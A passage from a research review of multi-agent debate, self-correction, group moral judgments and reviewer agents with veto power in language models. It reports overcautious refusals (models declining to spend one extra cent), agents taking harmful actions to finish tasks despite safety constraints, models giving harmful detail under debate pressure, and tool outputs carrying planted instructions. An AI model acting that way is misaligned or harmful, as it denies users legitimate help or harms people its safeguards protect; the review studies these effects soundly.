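Self-correction beat debate in every row, though chance could explain both differences for Llama. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, even reasoning from real solutions to unrelated problems helped more than reasoning about the problem at hand, perhaps because it contained useful methods.

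Revision improved accuracy much more than peer exchange did here, and more than a simple vote could have. On GSM-Hard, at least one of Qwen's ten opening answers was right for only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. Self-correction reached 61.0%. The first prompt limited each agent to four lines, so the later rounds probably helped by giving the model more space to work. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single Qwen agent ten times the usual output allowance and told it to check its work. On the MMLU questions, it scored 6 points higher than the ten-agent debate and used far fewer tokens.

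Debate increased agreement more than accuracy. On the MMLU questions, 90.1% of Qwen agents ended on their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction, but the debating teams were right less often. After reading their peers' answers, agents abandoned 12.9% of right answers and corrected 18.9% of wrong ones. These rates apply to different numbers of answers, so the higher correction rate doesn't necessarily raise accuracy, though Bertalanič and Fortuna call the exchange constructive. If 60 of 100 answers are right, agents abandon about 8 right answers and correct about 8 wrong ones, so average accuracy stays about the same, as the martingale argument predicts.

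The most striking figure is less reliable. Ministral agents were recorded as abandoning 70% of their right answers on GSM-Hard, but some of these cases may be replies that the 350-token limit cut off. The same limit had made 82% of Ministral's MMLU answers unreadable in a trial, and the researchers raised it only for MMLU.

### Identical and mixed debaters

Debate scored lower on average than independent answers even in a study of mixed teams, which might do better because their members make different mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues built 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate scored 1.04 points lower on average (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61), and 0.93 points lower on a second set of problems. It won only 83 of the 320 team-task pairings, though many were ties.

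Discussion corrected more errors in mixed teams, which overturned 63.7% of wrong opening majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Across the experiments, 7.6% of individual answers changed from wrong to right, and 4.0% changed from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before discussion to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level through five rounds.

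Extra independent answers from the same models helped at least as much as debate. In 19 pairings on knowledge questions, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points. In those pairings, debate gained an average of 13.5 points and voting gained 16.4. Mixing models is therefore useful, but a developer can get the benefit without discussion. Debate significantly beat voting in only one arrangement, on MMLU, where teams of four models with a second copy of the weakest gained 2.8 points.

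Deliberation between models of unequal strength can also introduce errors. When Huang and Caragea paired GPT-4o with a smaller Llama model, Llama corrected many of its own answers, but GPT-4o often changed right answers to wrong ones. An operator who already pays for the stronger model gains little from improving the weaker one unless the final decision also improves.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unconventional personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. Teams with three nearly identical personas lost between 4.2 and 7.3 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and teams with more varied personas lost less. Professional roles may be less harmful. In one test by Choi and colleagues, a team that included a "doctor" and a "psychologist" scored 84.2% on medical questions by debating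 and 82.4% by voting, a difference of five questions.

### Open-ended answers and shared errors

The evidence so far does not suggest that debate has an advantage on free-text answers, where voting is hard to apply. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and checked the claims against reference articles. Among claims that the articles could confirm or refute, 55.6% were correct after debate, compared with 54.6% for one model writing alone. Nine independent biographies, pooled for scoring, reached 64.6%. This comparison is looser than the others because pooling is not voting. In a small test by Choi and colleagues, quality scores for news summaries hardly changed between rounds.

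Debate did better in safety tests. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) had teams of three different models discuss harmful requests for three rounds. Some teams also had a "Socratic" agent, run on GPT-4o-mini, which questioned the others' assumptions and asked for evidence. The table shows the share of all replies that an automatic classifier judged unsafe. HarmBench requests were direct, while CoSafe requests were hidden in ordinary-looking dialogue. Team A combined Mistral, Llama and Phi models, and team B combined Gemma, Qwen and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1.

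| Method | HarmBench, team A | HarmBench, team B | CoSafe, team A | CoSafe, team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| Self-revision without guidance | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Debate with Socratic agent | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Self-critique with written principles | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
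| Socratic debate with stored lessons | 15.2% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Peer debate did better here than unguided self-revision, unlike in the mathematics tests. The larger improvement came from the questioner. The questioner is a different and probably stronger model than the debaters, but Asad and colleagues report that debate still made answers safer when a weaker open model replaced it.

They also tested whether more computation alone explained this. Each model in team B answered the HarmBench prompts five times independently, using more tokens per agent than the debate did. On average, 42.7% of the answers were unsafe, almost the same as with three attempts. All five answers were unsafe for 29.7% of prompts, and at least one was unsafe for 53.6%. For about three quarters of prompts, the five answers were all safe or all unsafe, so voting could not have changed the outcome.

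The best explanation for debate's advantage on safety is probably that a criticism or question changes the prompt, which can make a different answer likely. Independent samples help when errors vary from sample to sample, as slips in arithmetic often do, but if a model reliably complies with a harmful request, sampling it again produces the same mistake. The debaters were also different models, so one might refuse where another complied, but the mixed teams in the Ferreira tests had that advantage too and gained nothing over voting.

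Different instructions can also change the prompt without any debate. Self-critique with written safety principles produced fewer unsafe replies than Socratic debate without memory on HarmBench, but it did worse than a single answer on CoSafe. When Asad and colleagues gave self-critique extra revisions until it used about as many output tokens as debate, its performance levelled off or became unstable. They conclude that more self-critique cannot match debate.

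On HarmBench, that conclusion appears to depend on stored lessons. Whenever a debate produced an unsafe reply, another model explained what had gone wrong, and one version of the software added the five most relevant of these lessons to later prompts. In the main comparison, the debaters had this memory but the self-critics did not, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from debate. Another version turned the lessons into rules that rejected similar requests before the models answered. This reduced team B's unsafe replies on HarmBench to 0.2%, but most of that reduction came from these rules rather than from deliberation.

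Debate also made some safe replies unsafe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious answers to the HarmBench prompts and then gave harmful detail when other agents pressed them. This happened most often in a version where one agent attacked every answer and another defended it. A reviewer that can stop an action would therefore need to check the final answer even if the first one was safe.

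### Choosing which questions to debate

If voting fails mainly when the samples share an error, an operator could save money by debating only the questions where that happens. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested whether software can identify those questions from three votes. They ran two models of about 8 billion parameters on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Each debate took seven calls. Each method was limited to 960 output tokens per question, but with the Llama model the debates typically used 518 and the three votes 26, so debate had an advantage in computation.

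On 300 questions, Llama was right 40.3% of the time by voting and 43.7% by debating. Ministral did better by voting, with 49.0% right compared with 47.0% by debating. If a perfect selector had chosen the best of three methods (one answer, voting or debate) for each question, accuracy would have been 57.7% for Llama and 62.7% for Ministral. Those figures overstate what software could gain, because even three runs of the same method would sometimes differ by chance, and a perfect selector would always pick a run that happened to be right if there was one.

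The table shows how Llama's debates changed the result of the vote.

| Three votes | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled a correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three votes differed, debate rarely made a correct answer wrong, partly because few of those votes were correct. But 31 of its 47 corrections came on questions where at least two votes had agreed. The paper's abstract describes all 31 as unanimous errors, although only 17 were. When at least two votes agreed, debate spoiled about as many answers as it corrected, and the votes could not be used to predict which would happen. The pattern was similar but weaker for Ministral, where debate corrected 14 answers and spoiled 9 when all three votes differed.

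Debating only when all three votes differed was 1.3 points more accurate than the better fixed method for Llama and 1.7 points more accurate for Ministral. Both gains could be due to chance. Classifiers that also used the length of the question and its context did no better, but 300 questions are too few to train them well.

Hu and colleagues then looked for a way to detect wrong answers when the votes were unanimous. They showed Llama each of its 127 unanimous answers, asked for one reason the answer might be wrong, and told it to either change or keep the answer. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The criticism itself may have caused the changes, or the wording of the prompt may have favored "change". They did not run the obvious check of asking for a reason the answer might be right.

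## How discussion and ethical instructions change moral verdicts

When a debate changes a model's answer to a mathematics problem, a researcher can check whether the new answer is right, but moral questions often have no agreed answer. For example, a model might judge that a woman may break a promise to a friend to protect a stranger, then read two objections and judge that she may not. The discussion clearly influenced the verdict, but a researcher can't call the change helpful or harmful without taking a side in the dispute.

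Researchers can still test whether a verdict depends on something irrelevant, such as which model answered first. If it does, the process is unreliable whatever the right answer is. They can also compare verdicts with those of ordinary people, although this measures agreement, not moral correctness.

### Groups accept more direct harm

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models standard moral dilemmas. Working alone, each model wrote an argument and rated an action from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus. Each copy then wrote a private argument and rating.

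Groups were more accepting of harm in "personal" dilemmas, where someone directly hurts one person to benefit several, such as by pushing one person to their death to save five. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch. In personal dilemmas, being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8 (0.594 on a log-odds scale). If a model alone rated an act 5 or higher 30% of the time, the same model in a group would do so about 44% of the time. Pairs and triads did not differ significantly.

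The table applies the same conversion to the estimates for each model. The 30% starting point is only an illustration.

| Model | Group effect (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by | 30% alone would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 (significant in triads only) | 0.57 | 1.8 | 43% |

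One published discussion shows how a rating can rise. In the dilemma, an enemy will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2. Its partner agrees with the reasoning, stresses that the parent is acting under duress, and gives a 3. The first agent moves to 4, the partner introduces the idea of "moral resilience" and moves to 5, and both then stay there. In each turn, the agent praises the previous response and adds a reason on the same side.

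Extra sampling can't explain the shift, because averaging more independent ratings would leave the expected rating unchanged. But the experiment has no control that gives a solo model as many calls as a group. A pair makes 14 calls if both agents speak in every round and then reflect, while the solo model makes one. A single model that reread and revised its own rating six times might shift in the same direction. Only the groups were asked to reach consensus, which could also have contributed.

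### What might drive the shift

Earlier research found a similar shift in groups of people and attributed it to greater sensitivity to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the mechanism in language models is different and varies by model. For example, they describe GPT-4.1 groups as more willing to break a moral rule when breaking it brings the best outcome. Emotional language and other features of arguments that predict the shift in people did not explain it in the models.

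Their evidence on impartiality is hard to interpret. Their questionnaire separates equal concern for everyone from willingness to harm someone as a means to an end. According to the text, groups became more impartial, but in the results table the impartiality estimate is negative for five of the six models, while the estimate for willingness to harm is positive for five. If positive numbers mean higher scores in groups, as they do in the main results, groups became more willing to harm and no more impartial. If the signs are reversed, groups became less willing to harm, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding. The shift in ratings is therefore better established than any explanation of it.

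### Answering together or in turn

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate each other about 1,000 everyday disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". They chose the disputes that most divided human commenters. The models had to decide whether the writer, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, but could also ask for more information.

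In the simultaneous version, two models answered independently. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and responded again, for up to four rounds. The models could change their answers only when they first disagreed, so the last column divides the published rate by the share of disputes on which they did.

| Debate | Model | Changed its first verdict, all disputes | Changed it, where the models first disagreed |
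|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 9% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | 73% |
| Claude and Gemini | Gemini | 33.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 seems almost never to change its verdict here, but it behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. When Claude went first and GPT-4.1 read its verdict before answering, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of disputes, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first and 66% when they answered independently. In a statistical model fitted to all the debates, each verdict GPT-4.1 had already read in a round multiplied its odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2, compared with 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude.

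GPT-4.1 therefore tends to keep a verdict it has already given and to adopt one it reads before answering. Counting changed verdicts would miss most of the second effect, because it happens before GPT-4.1 records a verdict. Because of these tendencies, the order of speaking can decide the outcome. In three-way debates, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of disputes towards clearing the writer when it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but not when Claude spoke second. A pipeline with several reviewers can avoid this problem by collecting all their verdicts before any of them reads another's.

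Verdicts can also change without any debate, so the flip rates need a baseline. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model alone three times on the same disputes. The verdicts from these runs differed from those in the first round of debate, before any exchange between models, on 13% to 15% of disputes for GPT-4.1, 22% to 29% for Claude and 46% to 47% for Gemini. Gemini cleared the writer in about 51% of disputes with the debate instructions and 27% without them, so the instructions caused part of its difference. Gemini's 41.2% change rate in debates with GPT-4.1 is therefore no larger than the change caused by a new prompt and a rerun. A control in which Gemini reread its own verdict without an opponent would show how much the arguments mattered.

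Some evidence suggests that the arguments did matter. When debates ended in agreement, the values the two models cited became 30% to 60% more similar, compared with 6% to 17% when debates ended without agreement. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal boundaries and autonomy after changing their verdicts. But a model that changed its verdict merely to conform could also borrow the other side's reasons. On factual questions, *Silent Dissent* (2026) found that when agents yielded to a majority, their internal activity still carried traces of their original premise.

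### Newer models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the utilitarian group experiment on newer models. The closest, *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026), tested how models respond to group pressure on 78 moral dilemmas. A model gave its opinion on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three copies of itself that the researchers had assigned to particular positions, and answered again.

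GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max all became more confident in their opening answer when one copy supported them and two opposed. When all three copies opposed them, the average probability of the opening answer fell by 38 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 13 for Qwen-3.7-Max, but rose by 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The two weakest models in the study, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence steadily as opposition grew.

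These results suggest that some current models would keep their position when a panel is divided, and that a single dissenter can make a large difference. The researchers assigned the opposing positions and measured only whether the model kept its own, so the results do not show whether free discussion still makes models more willing to accept harm.

Another 2026 study, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that prompt wording can change a model's moral verdicts. It re-examined a claim that OpenAI's reasoning models give more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. On the trolley dilemma, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several, rewording the prompt removed the difference, and GPT-4o then gave the utilitarian answer 99% to 100% of the time. The solo and group prompts in the Keshmirian experiment also differed, so some of the group effect could come from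 the wording.

### Ethical frameworks as instructions

Unlike a discussion, an ethical instruction needs no extra model calls, since it only adds a few words to a call the software already makes. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether such instructions make models more flexible about rules. They wrote ten scenarios, each with six levels of rule-breaking, and gave them to 303 people in the United States and to 13 models. In one, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3% would buy it, while the models almost always refused.

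The researchers then told four models to reason by a named ethical theory, either deontology (judging acts by duties and rules), consequentialism (by their results), or virtue ethics (by the character they express). The models adopted each theory's vocabulary but mostly kept refusing. Under consequentialism, GPT-4o argued that spending the extra cent could upset the friend and damage trust. Under virtue ethics, it argued that buying the flour would be a small breach of integrity. GPT-4o's refusal rates with the virtue ethics prompt still differed significantly from people's on all but two of the combinations of scenario and level that could be compared. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most flexible of the four models, differed on all but eight.

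Asking for step-by-step moral reasoning only slightly reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and the human rate, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. Training GPT-4o on 50 human answers with explanations reduced its gap much more, from 42.6 points to 15.9, and to 23.6 on scenarios outside its training. The human answers came from laypeople. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policies more strictly, but the models' answer in the flour scenario is still hard to defend.

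A general theory may have so little effect because a model can use it to justify either choice. For example, a model could defend either keeping to the budget or buying the flour on the grounds that it respects a duty, avoids upsetting a friend and shows integrity. More specific instructions leave less room for this. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) found that a stated ranking, such as "truth is more important than loyalty", steered models' choices better than examples of past decisions did.

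### From verdicts to actions

The group discussions, the Reddit debates and the exceptions test all measured stated verdicts, not actions carried out with tools, and a model's actions can differ from its verdicts. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked models in separate calls what a person in a scenario should do and what the model itself would do in that person's place. Under pressure such as a threatened job, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct chose an action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap, but a model trained differently from the same base weights did not.

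When these two models reasoned about the stakes before choosing, their choices moved back towards their own judgment. But the reasoning seemed to strengthen obedience to written rules more than concern for people. It moved OLMo-3 towards following an approval rule even in scenarios where doing so would harm someone absent. These "actions" were choices from a menu, so they are only a step closer to tool use.

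Ethical instructions can greatly change how agents act in simulations. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drove tractors in a farming game. When an animal blocked the route, the agent could drive over it without penalty or, usually, go around it by spending a little fuel. One version of the prompt listed "your morality" among the things the team would be scored on, but didn't define it or mention animals. The table shows how often two models drove over the animal.

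| Model | Neither | Moral criterion only | Reasoning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 94.3% | 98.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.3% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 5.4% |

Reasoning had little effect without the moral criterion, and for Haiku the criterion also had little effect without reasoning. The results probably differ from those of the flour test because this prompt made morality part of the goal, whereas the framework prompts only named a style of argument and left the rule in place. The effect was also fragile, as a four-point section on driving mechanics raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 5 from about 3% to 18%. The moral criterion also did not significantly reduce theft of the neighbour's corn, which the game never presented as a moral choice.

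Naming an ethical theory in an agent's instructions can also make its actions worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, put agents in simulated conflicts between finishing a task and obeying a safety constraint. Without an ethical instruction, 70.3% of runs ended in a harmful action. The figure rose to 98.7% with a utilitarian instruction and 92.9% with a virtue ethics instruction. It fell to 65.6% with a deontological instruction, but that drop could be due to chance if each condition had 400 runs, as each model did in the main experiment. Telling agents instead that they were accountable for the outcome reduced the figure to 57.6%.

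### Restated principles and the power to veto

A stage that only reminds the agent of broad principles is therefore unlikely to improve its decisions. The reminder may change how the agent words its justification without changing the decision, as in the flour test, or give the agent an excuse for harm, as the utilitarian prompt apparently did. The stage is more likely to help if it names the consideration the agent is overlooking and the agent then reasons about it. Discussion affects verdicts more, but part of its effect comes from speaking order and pressure to agree.

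This evidence does not apply directly to a stage with veto power, such as the Superego agent or the Will in SAFi. The framework prompts could work only by changing what the model decided, whereas a veto can block an action the agent has already chosen.

The exceptions test suggests that such reviewers could be too strict, since a model that refuses to overspend by a cent would probably also block other agents' reasonable exceptions. If the agent itself refuses to buy the flour, a veto can't help because there is no action to stop; the reviewer would have to override the refusal or ask the agent to reconsider. The group experiment suggests the opposite risk for a panel that discusses each case before ruling. If the shift towards accepting harm carries over from dilemmas to proposed actions, which Keshmirian and colleagues did not test, the panel would let through some harmful actions that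 each member would have blocked alone.

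## Reviewers that can reject or replace a decision

A reviewer's strictness affects outcomes only through what happens after its verdict. Whether its rejections lead to more helpful or more harmful changes to the decision depends as much on the agent as on the reviewer.

### The net effect of one review

Suppose an agent proposes a decision, a reviewer accepts or rejects it, and the agent revises once after a rejection. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *d* the chance that the reviewer rejects a wrong proposal (its recall) and *r* the chance that the revision then repairs it. Let *f* be the chance that the reviewer rejects a right proposal (its false-positive rate) and *b* the chance that the revision then breaks it. A share e·d·r of all decisions changes from wrong to right, and a share (1 − e)·f·b changes from right to wrong. The success rate therefore changes by

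e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·b.

The table applies this to a reviewer with d = 0.5, r = 0.5, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

| Agent's error rate | Gained from repairs | Lost from broken decisions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 points | 2.4 points | +2.6 points |
| 10.7% | 2.7 points | 2.7 points | 0 |
| 5% | 1.25 points | 2.85 points | −1.6 points |

The same reviewer helps the weaker agent but harms the stronger one, because the stronger agent is right more often, which leaves the reviewer fewer errors to fix and more chances to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

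This calculation gives repaired and broken decisions equal weight. With the 5% agent, the reviewer breaks about 2.3 decisions for each one it repairs. The reviewer would still be worth having if an average repaired error mattered more than 2.3 times as much as an average broken decision, which is plausible for an agent that can delete a colleague's work.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) uses the same accounting but merges the four chances into two: the share of wrong answers an extra call repairs (d·r) and the share of right answers it breaks (f·b). The call helps only if the repair rate is more than (1 − e)/e times the breakage rate. That multiple is 3 for an agent that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, a call that breaks more than one right answer in 19 lowers the score even if it repairs every error.

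In an older test that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems, and the number it got right fell from 191 to 183. It had only nine wrong answers to correct, and it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones.

### Why a reviewer's rates may not carry over

The formula is exact for decisions someone has already scored, but it's risky to assume that a reviewer will correct and introduce errors at the same rates with a different agent. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong the second time, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and got only 10 of its 173 right answers wrong, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

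Repair may also become harder as agents improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy repaired only 16.7% of its own errors, while two less accurate models, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, repaired 26.8% and 29.1%. A strong model's remaining errors are probably the difficult ones. If *r* were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the 5% agent in the table would lose 2.1 points by using the reviewer.

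Even 0.5 may be too high for hard problems. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tracked answers that models changed during debate or self-review. Across their tests, the new answer was wrong in 53% to 94% of cases.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found the same trade-off in agents that take many steps. They trained a small critic to predict from an agent's steps whether the run would fail. It rated a step from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run about 94% of the time. When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software undid the agent's last action and made it try again.

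The table shows the share of tasks completed. HotPotQA questions require facts from several articles, and ALFWorld is a simulated household.

| Agent | HotPotQA, no critic | HotPotQA, critic with veto | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, critic with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

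An accurate critic thus lowered one agent's score by 26 points and left another's unchanged on the same questions. On ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always fail, intervention did no harm. In a 50-task pilot with Qwen, it turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. Qwen's success rate still rose because it failed 89% of the time without intervention, so the corrected failures added 10.7 points and the lost successes removed 6.2.

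Most of the harm on HotPotQA came from the interruptions themselves. When the software interrupted Qwen at random steps, as often as the critic would have, the agent scored 49%, compared with 51% in the matching run with the critic. In nearly all the lost tasks, the software intervened in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that vetoes from a perfect critic would add 4 to 8 points on these questions, while running the agent twice and always picking the better result would add 7 to 11. Neither is achievable in practice, but the comparison suggests that a second complete attempt could raise scores more than an interruption could.

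### One set of solutions, three reviewers

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured all the quantities in the formula while changing only the reviewer. The agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers judged these solutions: the agent's own model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which can solve almost none of the problems. Each reviewer read the problem and the last 2,000 characters of the solution, then either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written criticism. After a rejection, the agent revised once.

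| Result | Agent's own model | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Rejected and repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected and changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected but still the same wrong answer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected and broken | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Final right answers, of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
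| Extra tokens per problem | 1,539 | 2,844 | 685 |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised the score by 12 points without making any correct answers wrong, a gain that chance can't plausibly explain. Self-review caught more errors, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. The difference between the final scores, 58 with self-review and 64 with gpt-oss-20b, could also be due to chance. Review by Llama doubled the number of tokens used and didn't change any answers.

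Self-review had high recall partly because it rejected so many answers, including 18 (35%) of the right ones. These mistaken rejections did little damage only because the agent ignored 15 of them. The agent acted on the other three, and all three answers became wrong. If it had acted on all 18 with the same result, the final score would have been 43.

At these rates, self-review would lower the score of any agent with an error rate below about 24%. An agent with a 5% error rate would lose about 4.5 points. These estimates are rough because they depend on only three broken answers.

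Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability affects which answers it rejects much more clearly than how well the agent repairs them. But the repair results differ more between reviewers than the paper suggests. In its discussion, the rates at which the agent replaced one wrong answer with another are nearly identical, 39% after self-review and 43% after review by gpt-oss-20b, but these are shares of all rejections, including those where the agent kept its answer. Of the answers the agent changed, 66% ended as a different wrong answer after self-review, compared with 50% after review by gpt-oss-20b.

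The test also does not show that using another company's model is enough, because Llama came from another company too. The better reviewer used nearly twice as many extra tokens as self-review, and the test had no same-budget control. Sixteen per cent of gpt-oss-20b's reviews failed because of a provider's rate limit and were counted as acceptances, so its measured recall is probably too low.

### Criticism the agent doesn't use

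The chance of repair, *r*, depends partly on whether the agent acts on criticism. *Precise but Uncoupled* compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition problems. In one, a planner and a solver worked with a dedicated reviewer, and in the other, three peers discussed a shared answer that all of them had to approve.

The dedicated reviewer's objections were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the peers' objections. But the dedicated reviewer's team changed its answer after only 33.6% of useful objections, while the peers did so after 93.5%. The peers' final accuracy was also higher, at 89.2% compared with 85.2%.

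The peers used about 616,000 tokens per problem and the dedicated reviewer's team about 400,000, so part of the peers' advantage may come from more computation. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working context recovered part of the gap.

### When the reviewer writes the replacement

When a reviewer overrides a decision, the agent cannot ignore a bad criticism. If only one option is right and the reviewer replaces it, the decision always becomes wrong, so *b* is 1.

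*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) tests how much of this power a reviewer should have. Each task offers seven policy options and describes seven imaginary parties with different preferences. The agent must first rule out any option too far from what one protected party wants. It must then choose the remaining option with the smallest total distance from everyone's preferences.

Ali gave the reviewer proposals of three types: the best option, an option that broke the protected party's limit, and an option that respected the limit but was not the best. The reviewer recorded the relevant figures, judged whether the proposal broke the limit, and recommended an option. Ali then applied two rules to the same recorded review:

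- Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation becomes the decision.
- Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the reviewer's record correctly shows that the proposal breaks the limit and the replacement respects it. Ordinary code checks the record.

Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each reviewed 96 proposals of each type. They did the same for a second set of tasks, in which the agent had to choose a portfolio of public projects that maximised public benefit while staying within budget and covering enough of a protected group. The table shows how broad override affected proposals that respected the limits.

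| Reviewer and task | Best options replaced with worse ones, of 96 | Other acceptable options replaced with the best, of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, policies | 85 | 2 |
| Mistral, policies | 85 | 6 |
| Qwen, project portfolios | 57 | 49 |
| Mistral, project portfolios | 39 | 84 |

The evidence gate made none of these changes, good or bad. When a proposal broke a limit, the gate reached the best option as often as broad override did, except in two portfolio cases with Qwen.

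The rules prevent the gate from spoiling a best option or improving an acceptable one, so the finding is how often each reviewer would have done either. Which rule is better again depends on how often the agent already proposes the best option. Leaving aside proposals that break a limit, the gate does better on the portfolio tasks if that share is above 46% with Qwen as the reviewer, or above 68% with Mistral. On the policy tasks, where both reviewers were poor at finding the best option, the thresholds are only 2.3% for Qwen and 6.6% for Mistral.

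The form always asked the reviewer to name an option, which may have encouraged it to make a change. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks, giving the reviewer an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. The two models responded in opposite ways.

| Outcome under broad override, of 48 proposals of each type | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best option replaced with a worse one | 0 | 48 |
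| Option that broke the limit replaced with one that respects it | 27 | 47 |
| Acceptable option replaced with the best | 0 | 30 |
| Acceptable option replaced with one that breaks the limit | 0 | 5 |

Qwen kept every proposal that respected the limit and 19 that broke it. Mistral replaced every best option it was given, three of them with options that broke the limit. Neither model escalated. A developer who tested this form only with Qwen would conclude that it prevents harmful overrides, but it didn't prevent Mistral's. Adding the evidence gate kept Mistral from replacing any of the 48 best options and prevented the five new violations, but it also blocked Mistral's 30 improvements.

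Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the 96 policy tasks and then review them in a separate call. Qwen chose the best option 8 times. Broad override corrected two of its other choices but replaced seven of those eight with worse ones, while the gate corrected one choice and made none worse. Mistral chose the best option 4 times. Broad override corrected six of its other choices and replaced all four of the best ones with worse ones. The gate changed none of Mistral's outcomes, so broad override did slightly better with Mistral.

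Both reviewers are small by current standards, and a program could have computed the best option in every task, which is true of few real decisions. But many real decisions include a limit that code can check, such as a budget or a list of permitted recipients, and an evidence gate needs only that limit.

### Checks before each tool call

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested vetoes on agents that use tools. Its 580 simulated scenarios cover work such as customer service, email and finance. In about a third of them, a tool returns troublesome output, such as incomplete data or planted instructions.

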